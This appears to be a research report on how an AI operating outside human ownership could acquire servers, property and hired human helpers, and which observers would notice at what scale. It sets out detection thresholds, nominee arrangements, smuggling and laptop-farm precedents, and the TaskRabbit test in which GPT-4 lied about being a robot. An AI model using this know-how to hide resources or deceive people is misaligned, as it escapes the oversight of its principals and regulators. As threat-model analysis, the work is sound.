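When an AI agent works inside a firm, the payment company already knows which firm it works for, so it would be more useful to check what the agent is allowed to buy. Gong thinks the important question is whether each step stayed within the mandate from the human or institution. If a firm authorises its agent to buy office supplies and the agent tries to rent eight GPUs, a payment system with access to that limit can refuse the payment. But a limit as loose as "business expenses" would let the rental through, and somebody would have to read the records afterwards to catch it.

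### The human whose name is on the title

An AI with no lawful owner may end up depending on a nominee, a human who holds property in his own name for someone else. Suppose the AI with $1 million a year buys a $400,000 server and has it delivered to a company with one human owner. He could sell the server and keep the money, lock the room and keep everyone out, or hand the server to the police.

Bayern recognises this weakness in software-run LLCs. If the founder stays on as the sole member, the founder can by default rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take the company's gains. He calls the arrangement "fragile" because it depends on the founder's continued cooperation. The arrangement avoids most of his dispute with Scherer, since nobody doubts that a company can have one member, but it leaves a human in control of everything the company owns. Qu and colleagues describe a similar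 problem with a wallet that an agent shares with its developer. The developer can withdraw the funds and so stop the agent from operating or copying itself.

A dishonest nominee can cheat a hidden human owner too, but a court can sometimes recognise that person as the real owner. In *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), a divorce case, the UK Supreme Court decided that companies held seven properties in trust for the husband who controlled them, so his wife could claim the properties. If a judge looked behind a nominee in the same way and found an AI, the judge could not recognise the AI as the owner. The money might belong to the AI's developer or to the people it came from, and the judge could well order the nominee to hand it over to them.

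The AI could lose the property even if the nominee is honest. His heirs may inherit the company if he dies, his creditors may take it if he goes bankrupt, and his spouse may get it in a divorce. The AI would have no standing to argue in court that the property wasn't really his, and making the argument would reveal the arrangement.

An AI can protect some of its money from a nominee by keeping it in cryptocurrency, which he can't spend without the wallet's key. The key doesn't protect a server, company or bank account in the nominee's name, so the AI has to trust him more as it turns more of its income into ordinary property.

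Many nominees would probably cooperate as long as they were paid and nobody asked questions, especially if they believed they were working for an ordinary businessman abroad. Their position changes when a bank or tax office asks where the money comes from. A nominee who has signed a false statement may be committing a crime, and reporting the arrangement could be his best way to reduce the penalty. He may know little about his employer, but he can give investigators the company's records and the keys to the building.

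## How visible are large purchases of chips, buildings and power?

A nominee who buys one server deals with a salesperson and a delivery driver. An AI with $100 million a year could buy 250 servers, which would need a building and roughly 3 megawatts of electricity, about as much as 2,500 American homes use. Many more people would handle that order, and some of them would visit the site.

### Who handles an order for 250 servers

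| Who | What they usually record | What they have reason to question |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Which server builders and large customers get its chips | Illegal exports and resale |
| Server builder or distributor | The buyer's company, the delivery address, the payment and the serial numbers | Whether the buyer can pay, and whether the goods are going to a restricted country |
| Shipper and customs officers | The declared contents, weight, value, sender and recipient | False descriptions, unpaid duty and missing licences |
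| Insurer | The value and location of the equipment and its protection against fire and theft | Whether the risk is as the buyer described it |
| Landlord | The tenant, the use of the building and the power it needs | Unpaid rent, fire and overloaded wiring |
| Electricity company | The load the customer wants, then how much it uses | Whether the local grid can cope and the customer will stay long enough to pay for upgrades |
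| Planning authority | The building's size and use, and often its generators and noise | Breaches of local rules |

Most of these people want to protect themselves from losses. An electricity company that installs a new transformer cares whether the customer will still be paying in ten years, but it doesn't need to know what the computers are working on. An insurer may send a surveyor to inspect $100 million worth of equipment, mostly for fire hazards.

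Chip makers pay more attention to the final customer than most sellers do, because they can get into trouble over exports. In *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, Maruccia quotes an Nvidia spokesman who said the company tracks sales of its GPUs, even older ones on the second-hand market, and won't repair restricted products. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia told data-centre operators in November 2026 that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. This condition, like the US rule on remote access from the same month, concerns customers' nationality.

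Very large orders can also bring the chip maker to the site. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites a broker's account of a $120 million order, large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, who wanted to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI counts the order's 2,400 chips among those smuggled into China, so if the broker was telling the truth, the inspectors visited a hidden buyer while checking the installation.

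### Two smuggling cases

Chip smuggling is the closest thing to an experiment on whether people in the supply chain notice a hidden buyer. The United States has required a licence to send advanced chips to China since October 2022, so smugglers have had to deal with most of the people in the table while hiding who the real customer was.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation that led to one of the main prosecutions. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them.

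The authorities seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, about a third of the $160 million. Epoch AI infers from the plea deal that 1,776 chips reached China. At $30,000 each, they would be worth about $53 million. The department did not explain in its announcement what first led investigators to the network. But prosecutors accuse one of the two other men charged of planning a false story to get goods released from federal detention, so officers must have detained some goods before the later arrests.

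The largest case is more than fifteen times that size. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes charges brought in March 2026 against three men accused of diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers from a US manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of them went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025 alone. The announcement doesn't mention any recovered servers.

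The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) says the men are associated with the company. They include its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw. Supermicro is not a defendant. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court has postponed his trial to March 2027, according to Gerut's (2026) *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, though Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* still gives the earlier date of November 2026. The third man is a fugitive.

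The scheme began around October 2023, according to the indictment, so about 29 months passed before the charges became public. During that time, three sets of people had a chance to look into it:

- In 2024 a Supermicro board member reviewed 11 export transactions. She found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get round export controls or knew of any diverted products. Gerut points out that the alleged smuggling was going on at the time.
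- In August 2025 Supermicro audited the servers that the front company was supposed to be storing.
- In December 2025 a Commerce Department officer inspected them too.

Prosecutors say the defendants tried to deceive both the auditors and the inspectors. Security cameras at the warehouse filmed some of the preparations, but the inspectors did not have the footage during the inspection. According to Epoch AI, the export-control agency, BIS, had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before prosecutors made the allegations public.

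The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that the front company accounted for one in every 20 dollars that Supermicro earned from 2024 to 2025. According to a passage of the indictment that Epoch AI quotes, the company could not have stored or used the "massive quantities of servers" it was buying. Anyone who compared the orders with the company's floor space and electricity supply could have seen this, but the seller knew only about the orders, and the landlord knew only about the space and power.

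Supermicro's second internal investigation ended in August 2026 and found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. The company dismissed some sales and technical staff for breaking its rules. If that finding is right, a company can sell billions of dollars' worth of hardware to a front without its top managers realising. The front had help from inside the company, though, and an AI would need to find or pay for such help.

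### How much smuggling goes unseen

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's newer estimate covers 2024 and 2025 together. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same computing power), with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Known allegations add up to nearly 300,000.

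Epoch AI reaches its estimate from two directions. In simplified form:

- Chips leaving lawful supply = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that anyone detects
- Chips on sale in China = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of smuggling that goes through sellers

The first calculation gives a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. The combined figure averages many simulated results, with more weight on the first calculation.

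The weakest number in the estimate is the share of smuggling that gets detected. Epoch AI uses a median of 25%, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud have found detection rates of 25% and 33%. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, while a note gives 10% to 60%. For the same set of alleged cases, a detection rate of 10% implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%. Nobody can use the estimate to work out how often smugglers get caught, because the estimate itself depends on a guess about that rate.

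The two organisations' results for 2024 are close, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be, because Epoch AI took the method and several of the numbers for its second calculation from CNAS.

Prosecutions also give a misleading picture of smuggling, since they show how schemes fail but provide little evidence of how often. Two cases, Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up 89% of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table of diverted chips. The Megaspeed figure comes from a gap between the 136,000 or more GPUs the company reportedly imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia counted at the company's sites, and smuggling has not been proven.

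The table includes almost no small deals, but reporters found them easily. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors selling restricted chips in China, many with only dozens in stock, and one seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. CNAS found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces. The two richer AIs could afford purchases of this size, very few of which led to a known prosecution.

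Prosecutors do bring some small cases. In November 2025 they charged four people over shipments of hundreds of GPUs that had begun in 2023. They also charged three people who allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company (MCAC, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, 2026). In June 2026 a court in California sentenced a man to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, 2026). So buying a few million dollars' worth of chips can attract attention, but this is far from certain.

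### What trade and procurement records show afterwards

Researchers have found even smaller purchases in public records. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million over about six months. It also traced 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China worth $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is less than the price of one eight-GPU server.

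The universities' purchases were visible because Chinese government records listed them. A private company doesn't normally publish what it buys, so an analyst couldn't find an AI's servers this way unless the servers crossed a border. C4ADS says its count almost certainly understates the total, because it covers only chips the documents explicitly mention.

Customs records can show a large gap without showing who is responsible. Fortune (2025) reported in March that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. In September 2026 researchers compared Chinese and Malaysian trade figures, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Officials in each country had records of their own side of the trade, but the gap became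 public only after this comparison.

Even when officials suspect a buyer, they may lack the staff to investigate. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS's annual enforcement budget is about $55 million. CNAS proposes that exporters notify BIS of sales and changes of ownership, that chips report their approximate location, and that whistleblowers receive rewards. A record of every change of ownership would help against any hidden buyer, but these proposals mainly cover chips outside the United States.

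### Where the comparison with smugglers fails

Smugglers had advantages that an AI might lack. They could meet suppliers, visit warehouses and rely on partners who knew what they were doing and wanted the profit. In the Supermicro case, the alleged leader sat on the manufacturer's board. The smugglers' customers were safe once the goods arrived, because selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China. An AI with no lawful owner would have no friendly state to ship its servers to. Police who learned where the servers were could seize them if the local courts agreed.

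But an AI could also have an easier time than smugglers. They had to get chips into a country where US law forbade them to go, and most of the checks they faced were designed to catch that. An AI's company could order, receive and use servers within the United States. It would not need an export licence, and customs officers would see at most an ordinary import by the server builder. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so another American order would hardly stand out.

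The November 2026 rule on remote access has the same limitation, since it covers only data centres abroad and customers with ties to certain countries. An earlier US rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have counted chips by customer. According to National Law Review, it would have let each foreign customer receive up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance a year without a licence, which the White House described as "roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs". An AI that bought 250 servers a year for use abroad, containing 2,000 chips, would have exceeded this limit. BIS withdrew the rule in May 2025.

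The smuggling cases show that sellers can deliver thousands of chips to a front company before anyone acts, at least when the front has capable human help. They don't show that an AI could obtain chips this way, or that an AI buying chips lawfully would attract as much suspicion as a smuggler.

### Finding a data centre from outside

Once the servers are running, people who never handled the order can find the building. Investigators have several sources to work with:

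1. Satellite images show construction, electrical substations, backup generators and cooling equipment.
2. Building and air-pollution permits often give the size of the site and the number of generators.
3. Applications to the electricity company state how much power the owner wants and when.
4. The cooling equipment gives a limit on the computing inside, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat.

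Suppose an analyst counts enough cooling units on a roof to remove about 15 megawatts of heat. That is enough for around 10,000 H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each. The building may hold far fewer, since operators install spare cooling and often build before they have the chips.

Epoch AI has used this kind of evidence to study sites much smaller than the largest. In November 2026 it estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Seven per cent of Colossus 2's power would be about 66 megawatts, though Horinger probably uses more for the same work because its Huawei chips are less efficient. A 66-megawatt site could run about 44,000 H100s, more than twenty times as many as the richest of the three AIs could buy in a year.

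Local people can be better placed than satellite analysts to see what is happening at a site. In April 2025 an environmental law group flew over xAI's data centre in Memphis and counted 35 gas turbines, although the company had applied for permits for only 15. Residents had already complained about pollution. The group understood what it saw because xAI's ownership of the site was well known and the group was looking for unpermitted turbines. The public argument that followed was about air quality.

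A 3-megawatt site is much harder to pick out. It uses about as much power as a medium-sized factory, and thousands of ordinary data centres are at least as large. If the servers are in a shared data centre, a satellite image shows the building but not the tenants. The size at which outsiders would notice a site therefore depends on whether it has its own building. A new 10-megawatt building with its own substation can be conspicuous, while a tenant using 10 megawatts inside a large campus may go unnoticed.

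BIS guidance from May 2025 told exporters to look more closely at sales to data centres above 10 megawatts. This threshold indicates what officials considered large, but analysts might be able to find smaller sites. Reaching 10 megawatts with H100s would take about 6,700 chips, or 830 servers costing around $330 million.

The European Union has a much lower threshold. Since 2024, owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment have had to report each centre's size and energy use every year. About 50 servers, costing $20 million, would reach that threshold. The rule is meant to save energy, and nobody has to report whose programs the machines run. But an official who already suspected a company could compare the data with its purchases.

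A request for 3 megawatts of power falls well below the thresholds for special rules on large electricity customers in Texas and Ohio. A 2025 Texas law requires new customers that want 75 megawatts or more to disclose whether they have similar requests pending elsewhere in the state. In Ohio, the utility AEP has special terms for data centres above 25 megawatts. These rules exist because speculative applications were clogging the queue. The local utility may still need to study a 3-megawatt request and send an engineer.

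Once a data centre is connected, its meter shows steady use day and night. This distinguishes it from most offices, but not from a cold store or a cryptocurrency mine. If the tenant pays the bill, the electricity company has little reason to investigate.

### Buying a business, land or infrastructure

An AI might prefer to buy a company that already has buildings, staff and customers. It would then have to deal with takeover rules, which vary a lot in what triggers them.

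Under the main American rule on mergers, many buyers in deals worth more than $133.9 million in 2026 must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, and usually wait 30 days before completing the deal. For deals up to $535.5 million, this duty generally depends on the size of the companies involved. Above that, it applies whatever their size, unless the deal is exempt. The filing must identify the buyer's ultimate parent, but officials use it to decide whether the deal would harm competition, and a buyer with no existing business in the industry seldom raises that concern.

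The AI with $100 million a year would need about 16 months to save $133.9 million. Ordinary server purchases don't count, however expensive, because the rule covers acquisitions of businesses and similar assets.

European and British merger rules are mostly based on sales. Under its main test, the EU reviews a merger if the companies have combined worldwide sales above €5 billion and at least two of them each have sales above €250 million within the EU. National authorities review many smaller deals. In Britain, the competition authority can generally review a takeover if the target has British sales above £100 million, or if the deal creates or increases a large market share. Companies don't have to notify the British authority of a deal.

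Share-disclosure rules can apply to much smaller sums because their thresholds are percentages of a company's shares. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of the voting shares of a company listed in the United States must report it publicly, normally within five business days if they want to influence the company. The report must state where the money came from and what the buyer intends. In Britain, the threshold is 3% for most domestic companies.

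A 5% stake costs $500 million in a listed company worth $10 billion, but only $1 million in one worth $20 million. The middle AI could therefore trigger this rule with one year's income. This would be a problem for the AI, because investors, journalists and the company's own managers read these reports and may contact the buyer. The rule doesn't apply to private companies, which include most small businesses.

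Foreign-investment rules often have no minimum price. In the United States, a government committee called CFIUS can review foreign takeovers of American businesses, some smaller investments and certain purchases of property near sensitive sites. The parties can usually choose whether to notify CFIUS, but they must do so for some deals involving critical technology or foreign governments. CFIUS has no general power over purely American buyers, so whether it can review a purchase again depends on which country the buyer comes from.

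Britain's National Security and Investment Act is broader. A buyer needs approval before acquiring more than 25% of a company that does certain work in sensitive sectors, including AI, data infrastructure and energy. The law applies at any price and to British buyers as well as foreign ones. Officials can ask who controls the buyer and attach conditions to the deal. Of the rules described here, this one gives officials the best reason to investigate an AI's nominee, but they have to rely on what the applicant tells them and what they can find out themselves.

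Critical infrastructure usually has its own regulator too. In the United States, the federal energy regulator has to approve many transfers of power and transmission assets worth more than $10 million, and state commissions generally have to approve sales of local utilities. The communications regulator has to approve transfers of telecommunications licences even when the price is low. These regulators ask whether the new owner has the money and competence to keep the service running, and they often hold public proceedings where customers and competitors can object.

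Much ordinary property, such as a workshop, a warehouse, a small private software company or a few acres in an unregulated area, can be bought without government approval. Land registries record the new owner, which may be a company. When a $2 million business is sold, the seller, the bank, the lawyers and the staff are the people most likely to wonder about the buyer.

### The size at which each observer begins to see a buyer

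The table converts the main thresholds into H100s and server costs, at $400,000 per eight-chip server. The power figures assume 1.5 kilowatts per H100 for a whole site and 10 kilowatts per server for the EU rule, which counts only the computing equipment. The costs exclude buildings.

| Observer | Roughly where attention begins | H100s | Cost of the hardware | Time for the AI with $100 million a year |
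|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server seller | One server | 8 | $400,000 | 1.5 days |
| EU energy reporting | 500 kilowatts | 400 | $20 million | 10 weeks |
| Chip supplier under the November 2026 rule, if the data centre is abroad and serves companies tied to listed countries | 12,000,000 TPP | 758 | $38 million | 20 weeks |
| Nvidia's installation inspectors, in the one order described above | $120 million | 2,400 | $120 million | 14 months |
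| Exporters following the 2025 guidance | 10 megawatts | 6,700 | $330 million | 3.3 years |
| Satellite analysts, for a site like Horinger | 66 megawatts | 44,000 | $2.2 billion | 22 years |
| Texas rules for large electricity customers | 75 megawatts | 50,000 | $2.5 billion | 25 years |

The seller sees every buyer, but with purchases this small it mostly wants to be paid. The other observers would probably never notice the AI with $10,000 a month. An AI with $1 million a year would look like any small technology company renting space for a few servers. It would take 20 years to reach even the European reporting threshold, unless it bought something in a regulated sector or a stake in a listed company.

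Only the richest AI would reach several of these thresholds within a few years. After its first year of buying, it would still have a 3-megawatt site, which satellite analysts have little reason to study. Its landlord, electricity company and neighbours would know that a data centre was there, but they wouldn't learn who was really running it unless one of them doubted the name on the contract.

An AI inside a large firm can attract less attention at any of these sizes. Suppliers and planners expect a cloud company to order thousands of chips, and they cannot tell that 20 of its servers are used for something its managers never approved. The managers could find out by counting the machines and comparing the total with the work they assigned. Nvidia found a shortfall of about 50,000 GPUs in a similar way, by counting those at Megaspeed's sites.

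## What will hired people do for an employer they never meet?

People have to unpack, connect and repair servers, so an AI that buys its own hardware also needs human help. In 2023 ARC Evals (now METR), a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, checked whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could get a stranger to do a small job for it. *The TaskRabbit example* contains the transcript.

The model hired a man through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and offered him $20 to open an online account. It couldn't open the account itself because that required solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. He finished within about 16 minutes of the first message. The model then asked him to solve more puzzles so it could log in, and he asked, with a laughing emoji, whether it was a robot. The model reasoned that it should hide that it was one, and claimed to have a vision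 impairment. He sent the next puzzle's solution five minutes later.

Humans helped the model a great deal. Researchers told it to hire someone and gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. One of them operated the web browser, following the model's commands even when they were unclear. When the model planned to pass a puzzle to another copy of itself, the researcher replaced that thought with a hint to ask the worker again. The login still failed, probably because the puzzle had expired.

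ARC Evals deliberately helped GPT-4, to explore abilities just beyond the models of the time, so the test shows little about what GPT-4 could do alone. It shows more about the worker, who became suspicious, accepted an unverified answer and carried on. But he was only one man doing a cheap and apparently harmless job.

### A website where AI agents can hire people

RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people, opened in February 2026 and claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 listings public on 20 February. The median offer was $25 per worker. One listing was for someone to meet a person outside a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Another offered $90 for the design of a robot's outer shell, with the explanation "I need a body", and attracted 31 applications.

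Of the 303 listings, 99 (32.7%) came through programmatic channels, which let software post without using the website's forms. This doesn't mean that autonomous AIs posted them. A human can write a listing and submit it this way, a simple script can post dozens from a template with no AI involved, and an AI model may be posting exactly what its user asked for.

Mehta and Deshkumar found signs of automation, such as an account that posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. That is good evidence that software did the posting, but it doesn't show whether a person or an AI decided what to ask for. Software that operates an ordinary web browser would look like a human in their data. So the number of listings from AIs acting on their own could be far below 99, or possibly above it.

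A worker had no reliable way to tell whether the poster was human either. The site labelled the poster "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 posted through programmatic channels.

Many people applied, but workers had filled only 295 of the 12,049 places advertised. One listing can ask for hundreds of workers, so there were far more places than listings. Mehta and Deshkumar report a fill rate of 97.4% because they divide the filled places by the number of listings. Dividing by the number of places gives about 2.4%. Elsewhere in the paper they give a fill rate of 0.8%, which doesn't match either figure.

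Even the 2.4% figure is a poor guide to one-person jobs, because a single request for 500 social media followers counts as 500 places. Counting listings is more useful, and about 50 of the 303, or one in six, had found someone. Of these, 39 had been assigned to a worker, nine were partly filled, and two were marked "completed" and showed someone hired. The other 35 "completed" listings showed nobody hired.

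There seem to have been enough willing workers, since the median listing had 29 applications. One researcher applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, did it and sent proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. Requesters who behave like this may make it harder for any unknown employer, human or AI, to attract good workers later.

Mehta and Deshkumar also tried seven simple screening rules, based on things like keywords, which flagged 52 listings (17.2%). They count 51 of these as real abuse, such as requests for mass account creation. But their six categories of abuse contain only 35 listings in total, and they tested the rules on the same listings they had already studied, so the rules' accuracy is unclear. The site seems to have had no such screening at the time. The rules would probably still catch some blatant requests, but they would not flag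 an ordinary one, such as a request to carry a box across town.

Employers on the site often wanted proof that the work had been done. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers 779 task listings from 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Of these, 48.5% required physical action. Employers asked for a photo in 37.1% of the listings and for proof of identity in 30.9%. In about a fifth, they wanted work, availability or evidence on several occasions.

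By then, 72 of the listings carried a label naming an agent or bot as the requester. Three-quarters of these required physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55.3% of those labelled human. Software employers may need more evidence because they can't inspect the work in person. But the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, and YeckehZaare chose this comparison after seeing the data. The labels also don't prove that an AI was in control. Over half of the 779 listings had already been cancelled. Both studies cover what employers advertised, so they offer little evidence about whether workers did the jobs well.

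### Recruits for sabotage in Europe

Human organisers provide better evidence of what people will do for a distant employer. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, people working for Russia have recruited Europeans online to commit arson, vandalism and other sabotage. *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, lists 151 incidents up to February 2026 and 172 people involved. ICCT found that about 95% of these people had no formal connection to Russian intelligence.

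Nearly all of the recruits wanted money. Around half travelled to the target country for the job, and most of those were paid only a few hundred euros. Convinced supporters of Russia often received several thousand euros. Recruiters commonly began with a small, simple job and then offered more money for more serious ones. Some recruits did not know who the client was.

Friends brought in some of the younger recruits, and some Ukrainian refugees heard from people they had known before the war. About 90% of the 172 also worked with at least one other person. An AI that could only send messages might find it harder to recruit without such connections.

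European security services claim to have prevented more attacks than succeeded, according to Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe*. The services have an interest in reporting success and can't count plots they never discovered, so the true success rate is uncertain. The article also says that using intermediaries saves Russia money but makes its operations less competent and less secret.

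Failure also matters less to these organisers than to most employers. Kinga Redlowska, quoted in RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), argues that even a failed attack causes fear and uses up police time. An AI that needs a broken server repaired gains nothing from a failed repair. It could hire someone else, but each attempt would add another person who knew about the job.

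Police have caught many participants, sometimes long after the event. Latvian police detained three suspects in spring 2025 over a plot that included an arson attack in autumn 2023. Security cameras filmed a man putting up pro-Russian posters on the Arc de Triomphe in Paris. Poland has arrested 62 people in its espionage investigations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells* (2026). But German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified the perpetrators, so the 172 known participants may not be typical of everyone involved.

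The organisers have mostly stayed out of reach. Only one case in ICCT's data involves operatives of the Russian security services. Investigative journalists at VSquare identified coordinators and clients in Russia behind a 2024 plot, but foreign police can't arrest them there.

Polish intelligence says that Russia has been moving from one-time online recruits to organised criminals and people with military or police experience. This suggests that people hired online for a few hundred euros could not reliably do the more difficult jobs.

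### Americans who hosted laptops for North Korea

Thousands of North Korean IT workers are trying to get into foreign companies by taking remote jobs, the FBI's cyber chief told Volz in an interview for *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream*. They often pose as Americans, so the companies send work laptops to addresses in the United States. Paid helpers keep the laptops in their homes, which are known as laptop farms, and let the North Koreans use them from abroad.

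In late September 2026 the FBI searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and seized about 187 devices, according to Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026). Prosecutors in Ohio also charged two Americans and ten people based in China over a scheme that earned about $3 million from more than 70 US companies. The security company CrowdStrike found two new cases a day that month and probably missed many more.

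CrowdStrike says the helpers solve "physical, financial, and legal" problems that the North Koreans cannot easily solve from abroad. An AI with no lawful owner has the same financial and legal problems, and it can't receive a parcel either.

Court cases give unusually exact figures for what this help costs. Three men let overseas workers use their names and homes, according to the Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme*. Two of them also took drug tests in person for the remote workers, as the department had reported when they pleaded guilty. The department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* describes separate operations run by Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince. Its *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology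 Worker Scheme* covers a larger group that worked under Kejia Wang.

| Helpers | Period | Their pay | What the scheme earned | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audricus Phagnasay, Jason Salazar and Alexander Travis | 2019–2022 | At least $3,450, $4,500 and $51,397 | $1.28 million | Forfeiture of $681,926, $409,876 and $193,265; 12 months in prison for Travis |
| Matthew Knoot | 2022–2023 | $15,100 | Over $250,000 | 18 months in prison |
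| Erick Prince | 2020–2024 | $89,000 | Over $943,000, with others | 18 months in prison |
| Kejia Wang, Zhenxing Wang and four others | 2021–2024 | Nearly $700,000 in total | Over $5 million | 9 years for Kejia Wang and 7 years 8 months for Zhenxing Wang |

Knoot received about 6% of what his scheme earned, and the first three men received just under 5% between them. Helpers who did more could charge more. Christina Chapman, who ran one of the largest known laptop farms, charged $176,850, according to Fortune (2025).

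These schemes worked for one to several years, which is a long time for an arrangement that depends on a hidden employer. The figures come from schemes that were eventually exposed, and undetected ones may have lasted longer. A typical helper also had a fairly easy job, because the remote worker did most of the skilled work once the laptop was running.

The FBI searched Knoot's home in August 2023, which ended his part in the scheme. In October 2024 agents searched eight places connected to the Wang case and recovered more than 70 laptops and other devices. The announcements don't explain what first led investigators to these places. But a company that discovers a false employee knows where it sent the laptop, so the helper is probably the easiest member of the scheme to find.

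The people who hired the helpers are much harder to arrest. Eight defendants in the Wang case remain at large, as do two North Koreans charged with Prince. Polish authorities did arrest one middleman, Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold stolen identities to the remote workers. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income* reports that he received five years in prison. He also agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million.

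Police can't arrest an AI either, but an AI would have no equivalent of a North Korean office in China, where organisers can stay if an American operation collapses. It also couldn't build trust by meeting people in person. Kejia Wang, by contrast, travelled to China twice in 2023 to meet people behind his scheme, including a former classmate he knew was North Korean.

### Checking the work and preventing theft

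An AI that hires people remotely has to find out whether they did the work. It can ask for a photo, as many RentAHuman employers do, or send a second worker to check. Human organisers sometimes pay for inspections too. After two arson attempts in Lithuania, Russia's network sent a Cuban citizen to assess the damage.

Inspections are relatively expensive for small jobs. If the AI pays $25 to have a parcel moved and another $25 to have someone check, the cost doubles. A $25 check adds only about 1% to the cost of a $2,000 wiring job, but an untrained person can't tell whether the wiring is safe. The AI would need to pay another electrician, who would also know about the site.

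Equipment that reports its own condition makes some jobs easier to check. If a technician connects a server correctly, the AI can log in to it. The AI would have more trouble checking whether he had copied the key to the room or told anyone what was inside.

Theft is harder to prevent than bad work. An ordinary employer can call the police or sue, but an AI with no lawful owner can't sue and may not want the police to visit. It would have to rely partly on the worker wanting to keep his job. Let m be the extra monthly pay he gets compared with his next-best job, T the number of months he expects to stay, and G what he could gain by stealing. If he cares only about money and doesn't expect to be punished, he stays honest when:

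m × T > G

Suppose a technician earns $1,000 a month more than he could elsewhere and works alone with an H100 worth $30,000. Keeping the job is worth more to him than stealing the chip only if he expects it to last more than 30 months. For a $400,000 server, he would have to expect more than 33 years. Most people wouldn't steal from an employer just because it would pay more, and stolen equipment sells for less than its normal price. Still, the extra pay gives little protection if the worker suspects that the job may end next month. The same problem applies, on a larger scale, to nominees who legally own an AI's property.

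The worker also has to trust the employer to pay. He may refuse to start before he is paid, because he can't visit his employer's office if the money doesn't arrive. An AI that pays in advance removes this risk for him but has less power over what he does next. It could pay a deposit first and the rest on completion, as many human customers do.

A worker may also do the job in his own way. Dylan Earl, a 21-year-old criminal, recruited four other young men and burned down a London warehouse connected to a Ukrainian company in 2024. His handlers were to pay him £9,000 but cut the sum because he had not waited for their final confirmation, according to The Moscow Times (2026). They could withhold money after the fire, but it was too late to control when it happened.

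Hiring a human manager would solve some of these problems, since a manager can visit a site and talk to people. Kejia Wang supervised at least five other helpers, and the group hosted hundreds of computers. But he also knew the organisers, set up companies and handled money, so he had far more to tell investigators than a helper who only kept a few laptops at home.

### Refusal and informing

The more people an AI hires, the more likely it is that one of them goes to the police or a journalist. If each of n workers independently has a probability q of doing so in a year, the chance that at least one does is:

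1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

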